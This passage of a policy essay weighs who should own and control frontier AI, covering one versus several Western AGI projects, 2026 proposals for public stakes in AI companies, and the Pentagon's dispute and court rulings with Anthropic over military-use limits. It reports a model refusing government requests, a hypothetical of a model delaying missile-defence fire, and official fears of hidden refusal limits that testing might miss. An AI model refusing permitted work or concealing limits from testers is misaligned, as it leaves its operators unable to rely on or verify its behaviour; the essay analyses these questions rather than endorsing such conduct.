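Patel concedes that if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. He expects many competitors at each level of the industry, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the cost of computing to leave only two or three leading developers. The evidence from 2026 favours Patel. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that freely available Chinese models were nearly as capable as some leading American ones and much cheaper. However, the gap could widen again if the leading company's AI starts to improve itself much faster than its rivals' AI does.

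Having many competitors does not prevent government abuse, which is Patel's main worry. He expects that within about a year of the leading companies building a model, many others will be able to train an equally good one, so a government that wants to watch its citizens will always find a willing supplier. He also distrusts regulation because he fears that terms like "autonomy risk" would let officials ban a model for refusing to help with surveillance. But he thinks some regulation is unavoidable and admits that he doesn't know how to design it safely.

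### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the choice more systematically in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. They compared how having one Western project or several would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of model weights.

A merger would end much of the race between Western companies, though teams inside the single project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may try to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could reduce the harmful part of the race without a merger, so Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit of merging might be small.

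Merging Western AI projects could increase or reduce the West's lead over China. Pooling computing power would probably speed up the West's work and increase its lead, giving it more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response. Bureaucracy could slow the Western project, and China might try to hinder it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

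The effect of a merger on the American lead depends on how China responds, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and Chinese developers in 42, a six-month American lead. If a merger makes the American work 20% faster, it takes 30 months, and the lead doubles to 12. If China then also works 20% faster, it takes 35 months, and the lead is only five. With these figures, the merger shrinks the lead whenever China's work speeds up by more than about 17%.

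Whether a single project would be more secure is uncertain for a similar reason. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's help. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%, so a single project could have a 20% chance and still be an improvement. But it would attract more determined attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is more likely to prevent theft by weaker attackers than by China, which has the resources and a strong motive.

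They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Without Western competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. The project would also have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so other people would have weaker AI than they would get from competing suppliers. It would probably work more closely with the government, because several projects would have to share the president's attention. All of this would make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power.

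They therefore judge that centralising is "probably net bad", though they stress how unsure they are. The judgment depends partly on their view that the chance of AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and that a merger would reduce it, could accept their reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. They say they could also be wrong for other reasons, for example if regulation fails to restrain the race between companies or if a single project is much easier to secure.

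Hadshar and Davidson reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but there is room for two as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. A leading company could gain an overwhelming advantage if AI took over its research, but governments could prevent this by requiring it to sell access cheaply, or to sell its rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models. Governments could also protect their security interests through contracts and partnerships with several companies. If they are right, Aschenbrenner has left out a practical option, in which companies keep developing AI separately while the government protects them from spies and requires approval before anyone trains a much more capable model.

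### Safeguards and allies

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad government project is greater than the average difference between one project and several. They suggest limiting the project to the first stage of training and to safety testing. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It could not lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies, and it would have to publish information about its models' abilities and risks. Aschenbrenner adds that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, and that Congress should know about the project, as it did not know about the Manhattan Project.

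These rules would help while the project still had to obey them. But as Hadshar and Davidson point out, a company shares its products because it would lose money otherwise, while a government project would share its own only because of a reversible policy. They had seen no plan that explained what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. Madison held that defences should be proportionate to the danger of attack, and a confirmation hearing held before the project starts falls far short of that standard.

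Allies could provide a check from outside the government. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, along with Japan, South Korea and NATO members. He cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it on anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945 Britain consented to the atomic attacks on Japan. But in 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, cut off nearly all atomic cooperation with Britain, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the bomb's use.

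Allies that make essential parts would have more leverage than Britain had. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies supply machines, materials or memory for advanced chips, so their governments could stop shipments if the project broke its rules. An embargo would work best while the project was still growing, before it had its data centres.

Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill have proposed Intelsat as a model for an allied public-private AI project. Several governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment, and Comsat, a private American company, began with about 61% of the votes. Other countries joined because they wanted the service, and the United States accepted the arrangement because it stayed in charge. The United States still needed some support from other members on important questions, which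 is a modest check but more than a purely American project would have.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives another reason to care about the membership, arguing that after a large enough surge in AI progress, the first project to build superintelligence might become a world government in practice without anyone deciding to create one. Bryan Caplan guessed that a single world state would have a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. Officials who set up an American project to beat China might unintentionally choose who governs the rest of the world.

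### Ownership without control

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern who should own AI companies, which is a separate question from who should run or regulate them. A share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a government can have either without the other. In August 2025 the American government bought almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It has more control over U.S. Steel, where it holds a "golden share" that gives it no claim on profits but lets it veto some decisions. It has used that position to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

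These are examples of soft nationalisation, in which a government gains control through contracts, stakes, security rules or pressure without full ownership. S. Yash Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun in this way. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion, and quotes an analyst who complains that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". India has also reportedly considered taking a small stake in Sarvam AI, which receives public support.

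The main proposals for AI companies differ most in who would vote the public's shares.

| Proposal | Public stake | Who would vote the shares | Who would regulate the companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50% | A seven-member commission within the Treasury | Existing agencies, with no new safety regulator | Has not passed, and lapses in January 2027 |
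| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of each leading American developer | Undecided | The government that would own the stake | No deal announced |
| Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett | Parts of the industry | Not specified in the published account of their case | Not specified in that account | A newspaper proposal |
| Kalash | Small stakes | A separate public fund, with few or no votes | Agencies kept apart from the fund | A policy proposal |

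### Sanders's 50% stake

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on 18 June. It would cover companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing shareholder's portion. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

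A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, and it would have a majority if one other shareholder voted with it. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying the public needs a "significant seat at the table". The commission's directors could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

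This would be much more than a claim on profits, but the commission could not easily do what Aschenbrenner wants a government project to do. The bill forbids it to use its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This rule is sensible for preventing price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from making all the leading companies slow down together, which is one of the main safety reasons for giving a single body influence over them.

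The commission would have some protection from the president, who would have to choose its members from lists that the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader submitted. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But one party could write all seven lists if it controlled both chambers.

The president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used nearly the same words to protect the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the Federal Trade Commission. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the ruling leaves a possible exception for bodies that exercise no executive power. A court would have to decide whether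 voting half the shares of the country's largest AI companies counts as executive power. If it does, the president could dismiss the commissioners and appoint more obedient ones from the lists.

Existing agencies would still regulate the companies, but every American would gain a financial interest in how they are regulated. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would aim to distribute 5% a year, or $350 billion, starting with payments of just over $1,000 a person. A safety rule that reduced the companies' value by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and cut the annual payment by about $100. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting reactors and protecting the public, but voters received no share of its budget.

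It is also unclear where the money for the payments would come from. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money when Sanders introduced the bill, and shares produce cash only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells them. The bill does not require the commission to sell any shares, and if it did sell them to fund the payments, it would gradually lose its votes. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true of the original cost, but people who had come to rely on the payments could still lose income.

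TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* said Sanders's bill had virtually no chance of passing. Critics it cites note that Norway's public wealth fund, which Sanders admires, limits its stake in any public company to 10%. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and the president could veto it.

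### OpenAI's reported 5% offer

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Avcioglu reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta might contribute similar stakes to a government fund, but it was unclear whether they would agree. Nobody had settled whether the government's shares would carry voting rights. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares in investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a public wealth fund.

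Altman argued that this was the best way to share the gains from AI. It would also help OpenAI, which wanted good relations with the government before selling shares to the public. The Tech Portal suggests that the stake could turn the state from a pure regulator into an investor with an interest in the industry's success. Sanders had already criticised this kind of offer in June as a way to "buy off the public".

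A 5% stake in OpenAI would create a much smaller direct financial conflict than Sanders's bill. A rule that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would reduce the value of the stake by about $4.3 billion, a small sum for a government that spends trillions. The political conflict could be larger, especially if millions of parents saw AI shares in their children's accounts. Without votes, the stake would give the government no additional formal control, and the government had already shown that it could delay a model without owning shares.

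Trump most recently said the US government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to Intel as an example. OpenAI was then reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

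### Partial nationalisation and its critics

Baig, the chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. They worry that AI could help criminals attack power grids or design a lethal pathogen, and that a few companies will turn their wealth into political power. They also think the public deserves a return because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data companies train AI on. Vikram Khanna restated their case in *Who should own AI?* (The Business Times, 2026) and then argued against it.

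AI has been compared with nuclear weapons and central banks, both of which governments control. The central bank is the more useful comparison for deciding who would vote a government's shares in AI companies, since many countries own a central bank but keep ministers out of its daily decisions. That independence needs legal protection. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the Supreme Court voted only five to four to let a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, keep her job while her case continued.

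Khanna answers that a government can fence off and guard uranium, but AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread to millions of laptops. He also expects state-owned laboratories to build safer but slower and less capable AI. The risk of catastrophe comes mainly from frontier models, so he sees no reason to nationalise chip factories or the thousands of companies that build applications. He wants the government to act as a referee, with compulsory testing, independent audits and incident reports.

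Khanna's position on the most capable models is less clear. He writes that the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown, which sounds like state custody. If so, he concedes much of Baig and Annett's case where it matters most. But he may mean only that a regulator should be able to switch those systems off, in which case he still disagrees with them about who should operate the systems.

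Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, opposes government ownership of AI companies in any form, from outright ownership to small stakes. He argues that officials would protect the companies they owned, that companies would compete for political favour, and that the country would fall behind its rivals. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the 1970s, concluded that it served the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. But the board never owned an airline, so the example also counts against regulation, which Thierer accepts in a general form as an alternative to ownership.

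Thierer's argument about speech is harder to answer. People increasingly get information from AI models, and an official with influence over a model's owner could press for answers that suit the government. What happened with the U.S. Steel plant shows that the administration will use its special rights over a company's business decisions. But a non-voting stake would give officials less leverage than a golden share, so his objection applies much more strongly to some proposals than to others.

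*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the blog Schneier on Security, proposes nationalizing the two companies once investors lose interest in them. The companies would then return to developing AI in the public interest, and researchers would earn civil service salaries or leave. This would avoid seizing profitable businesses, but the government could own models that few of the remaining employees knew how to improve or secure. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who runs the blog, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would prefer the public to influence AI as governments already influence airlines and drug companies.

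Kalash warns against a government acting as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. Kalash would put small stakes in a separate fund with limited voting rights and bar its managers from influencing regulators, so that the public could profit without this conflict of interest. This is the most careful of the ownership plans, but it would make the public richer without giving it much control over dangerous models. A tax could raise money for the same purposes without giving the government any shares.

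The administration does not keep these roles separate now. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and days later he announced the government's stake in the company. In late November 2026, he said he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had legal concerns. According to CBS News, the White House had already been instrumental in returning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to his job, and Trump owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says Congress never approved the government's portfolio of stakes, and he expects the new Democratic majority to investigate it in 2027.

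## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

A government can also try to control an AI company by using its position as a customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled the company a national security risk. Two federal courts then reached different results on whether the label was lawful, and commentators argued over whether a private company should be able to refuse such demands.

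### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements that summer. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

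That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include such a clause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave somewhat different reasons for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, which is an ordinary thing for a manufacturer to say about its product. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But his main argument about surveillance was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is a political judgment in which Anthropic has no special expertise.

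The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive commented to a military software contractor in January about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Pentagon officials took the comment as a sign that the company might object to missions already under way. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to the Maduro operation.

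Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without limits. These threats conflicted, because the label implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, while forcing Anthropic to supply it implied that Claude was essential to the military.

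Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A day after Hegseth's announcement, American forces attacked Iran, reportedly using Claude, according to WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026).

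### Two laws about sabotage

Congress wrote the supply chain laws to keep out suppliers who might tamper with government computers, for example by hiding a back door in a router for foreign spies. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two of them on 3 March. Both laws require him to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in whom they cover and which court hears challenges.

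| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, except that the list adds extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology across the government |
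| Court | A federal trial court, here in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld by two votes to one (25 September) |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges reached this decision by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military purchases during a war.

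### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling went against the government on nearly every claim. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Nobody now disputes that the warning was wrong, because Anthropic cannot change a model, shut it down or see what the military asks it after handing it over. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

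The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Criticising a customer shows little about whether a supplier would sabotage its own product. Lin also found that officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for sensitive work.

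She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. But she rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

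Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law, but they read section 4713 as not requiring a bad motive. They took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully. By that definition, they reasoned, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions".

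The majority then asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and deferred considerably to his judgment on national security. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the dispute over the foreign operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

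Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the start of the Iran war justified acting first and hearing Anthropic's objections later. He found no link between the company's speech and its exclusion, since the Pentagon had tolerated its advocacy for AI safety for years and acted only when it refused the contract term. He wrote that the case raised "profoundly difficult questions" about military AI, but that the president and Hegseth must balance the risks.

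Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate" covers only conduct like sabotage and malicious tampering. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that any contractor that enforced a restriction the Pentagon disliked would now have to give in or risk the same label.

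The wording gives each side some support. Congress had already used "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law and could have copied them, so its choice of broader words was probably deliberate. But under the majority's reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing, because anything they describe is also manipulation.

The majority's evidence of unreliability is weaker than its legal argument. One refusal it cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Claude refused to do anything during the foreign operation. The evidence would not persuade many engineers, though it may be enough for a court that asks only whether an official's fear was reasonable.

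The two courts' rulings are compatible on the wording of the laws but harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin was judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, so those actions may have been retaliation while the narrower exclusion was not. However, Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among the reasons it had become riskier, which fits poorly with the majority's finding that speech played no part.

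### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the court to agree to the request. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

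Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will rehear this one, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling removed the wider bans.

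### Refusing to supply and deciding policy

Palmer Luckey made the best-known argument for the Pentagon's side. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, quotes him as asking whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. Luckey pointed out that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier helps decide, executives whom voters cannot remove are helping to make military policy.

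This is a good objection to a contract that gives the supplier a continuing role in operations. Michael claims that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. No commander should have to wait for a software company's response. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its two limits. A fixed limit that the military knows about in advance is much less intrusive, because officers can plan around it or use something else.

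A company that refuses to supply a product also doesn't decide whether the government may have it. In 2016 Pfizer stopped selling its drugs for lethal injections, as more than twenty other companies already had. Legislatures and courts still decided whether to keep the death penalty. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to develop autonomous weapons with someone else's AI, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

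The Pfizer example also shows why Luckey is right to worry. Once nearly every manufacturer had refused, several states struggled to carry out executions, and Alabama eventually turned to nitrogen gas. If every leading AI company refused the same military use, the effect would be much like a veto. Luckey's argument therefore gets stronger as the number of willing suppliers falls. In February 2026 the Pentagon still had several willing suppliers, although WBUR reports that many analysts considered Anthropic's tools the best available.

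Luckey also equates elected leaders with the Pentagon. Congress is elected too, and the demand for all lawful uses came from a departmental memo, not a statute. Officials can interpret "lawful" in secret, as they did with the phone-records programme. If voters want the military to have autonomous weapons or to analyse Americans' data in bulk, Congress can authorise both openly and decide whether companies must help.

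Wiblin doubts that the public agrees with Luckey. He cites a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as to say the military should use them however it wants. The result makes it hard to claim that Anthropic was defying the public. But the ratio does not show whether most Americans support such limits, since it could mean 60% against 32%, or 38% against 20% with many people undecided. A poll also does not give a company authority. If it did, Anthropic would have to drop its limits whenever public opinion turned against them.

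Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. They would have little effect, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude and would probably never learn of a breach. Training the model to refuse would be more effective, since it would not depend on the company detecting the breach. But the appeals court's majority treats a supplier's ability to do this as a reason to exclude it, so limits that cannot stop anyone are the least risky for a company to set.

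### Depending on a supplier who might refuse

The Pentagon has a better argument than Luckey's, and it holds even if Anthropic was not trying to make policy. An army can fire a rifle whether or not the manufacturer approves of the war, but an army that builds its intelligence, planning and air defences around one company's AI depends on that company's continued cooperation and on what the company has trained the model to refuse.

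Suppose Claude helps run a system that must shoot down dozens of incoming missiles, too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A model trained to avoid killing without human approval might delay firing, and its operators might not discover this until the attack. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but no one can test every situation. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei himself says that nobody has solved the basic unpredictability of AI models.

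This problem affects every company's models, but Anthropic differs in that it has announced which uses it objects to. The Pentagon therefore knows which uses to test, but it also has a specific reason to suspect that future versions will refuse them. In its brief to the appeals court, the government said it was worried that Anthropic might add hidden limits before delivering a model and that testing might miss them.

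A supplier could also affect military operations by withholding its service. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the military already has, and Wiblin says that the contract also ruled out a sudden withdrawal. But a year-old model may be far behind the best, so a supplier still has a great deal of leverage if it can refuse to provide the next version.

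Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that companies may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military relies on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

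These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to put Claude in charge of missile defences. They may also justify refusing to buy AI for any critical system unless the supplier allows all lawful uses. The military has other ways to protect itself, such as keeping two suppliers for each important task or buying the right to run a model for a fixed number of years. But a second supplier costs money, and one AI model can't simply be swapped for another. A second supplier also wouldn't help if it adopted the same limits, which is plausible given that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

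### Declining a contract and punishing a refusal

The military's dependence on Claude justifies some of what the government did to Anthropic but not all of it. Ending the contract was plainly legitimate, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the military is also defensible, because if a contractor puts Claude into missile-defence software, the Pentagon depends on Claude even without a contract with Anthropic.

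Hegseth's original announcement went much further, and would have barred a company that made army boots from using Claude to write advertisements for hiking shoes. This would have done nothing to make military systems more reliable, and neither did stopping the Department of Veterans Affairs from using Claude. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. These measures make sense only as punishment or as a warning to other companies.

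The narrower exclusion that survives in court is harder to classify. The law normally requires the government to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. Hegseth skipped this step, citing an urgent threat to national security, but then gave the military 180 days to remove Claude. The difficulty of replacing important software during a war partly explains the long deadline, even if the military had stopped trusting Claude. But it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have taken a week to hear Anthropic's response first.

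Anthropic also argued that the government could have taken the less intrusive step of ending the contract without branding the company a security threat. The majority was sceptical. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion, and reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much.

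Most companies could not take the label so lightly. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would also cover a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government that does not pay its bills. A small contractor that gets most of its income from the Pentagon would probably give in before a court could rule, so it would be a poor check on the government.

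Wiblin defends the right to refuse as part of democracy, since a free country does not force people to work on projects they consider wrong. This is right as a general rule, but democracies have drafted soldiers and directed factories to make weapons. If Congress thought Claude was indispensable, it could pass a law requiring Anthropic to provide Claude. That would at least involve a public debate, a vote and rules that applied to other companies too. The Defense Production Act already gives the president some power of this kind, but it is unclear whether he could use it to make a company retrain a model or give up its terms of use.

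### Private power and the charge of naivety

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic had misjudged its position. Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if the comparison is right, a company that builds advanced AI is creating power that could rival the American military, and no government will tolerate that. In his view, Anthropic had to accept being subservient to the government or expect the government to try to destroy it.

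Wiblin replies that Thompson predicts what powerful people will do and then wrongly concludes that others should accept it. A shopkeeper can predict that gangsters will burn down his shop if he does not pay them, but this does not make it wrong to refuse. Wiblin also argues that the Pentagon did not behave as though it feared private power. It singled out one company while doing business with its competitors, and it did not ask Congress for a law to control the whole industry. It also accepted contract termination terms from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier.

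The Pentagon's demand would not have solved Thompson's problem either. If Anthropic had agreed to all lawful uses, it would still have owned Claude, trained every new version and had the same supposed power to rival the army. Excluding the company left it with its models and gave the military less access to them. Thompson's premise supports government oversight of every company that builds very powerful AI, or perhaps the kind of government project that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted, but not a blacklist for one supplier that wanted two restrictions in a contract.

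Thompson's argument has been moderately accurate as a prediction. The government did try to cut Anthropic off from much of its business, but the courts stopped the broadest measures, and the company continued to grow. In his reply, recorded on 25 March, Wiblin said that Anthropic had a good chance of winning a preliminary injunction and might set a precedent that protected the whole industry. Anthropic won the injunction the next day. But six months later, the appeals court set a precedent that makes it easier for the government to exclude domestic suppliers. Anthropic was not naive to fight, since it won a great deal in California, but unless the full court reverses the appeals decision, the fight will have left other contractors with less protection.

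### The charge of hypocrisy

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin has called for government oversight of AI for years, so the accusation applies to him. He answers that people may care about how a government uses its power as well as whether it has any. Someone can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets for safety and still object if the chief demands bribes from drivers.

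The answer is persuasive, but it has a problem, which Wiblin partly concedes. A person who supports a government's authority only when they like its decisions does not really support its authority. He thinks people should weigh the fairness of a process against its results in each case, and he sees no hypocrisy in admitting that the two can conflict.

A simpler reply to Andreessen is that most supporters of oversight want the government to set safety rules for AI companies and inspect them. The Pentagon, as a customer, wanted a company to remove restrictions on the Pentagon's own conduct. People can support that kind of oversight without supporting the Pentagon's demand, just as they can want chemical plants inspected without supporting an army that demands nerve gas from them.

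But opposing the Pentagon's conduct is not a reason to trust Anthropic. A commenter replying to Wiblin on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people in that community were supporting the company more and more uncritically because it was standing up to an obvious villain. Anthropic chose its two limits itself and could abandon them if it wanted the Pentagon's business back badly enough.

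## How officials could use AI to seize power

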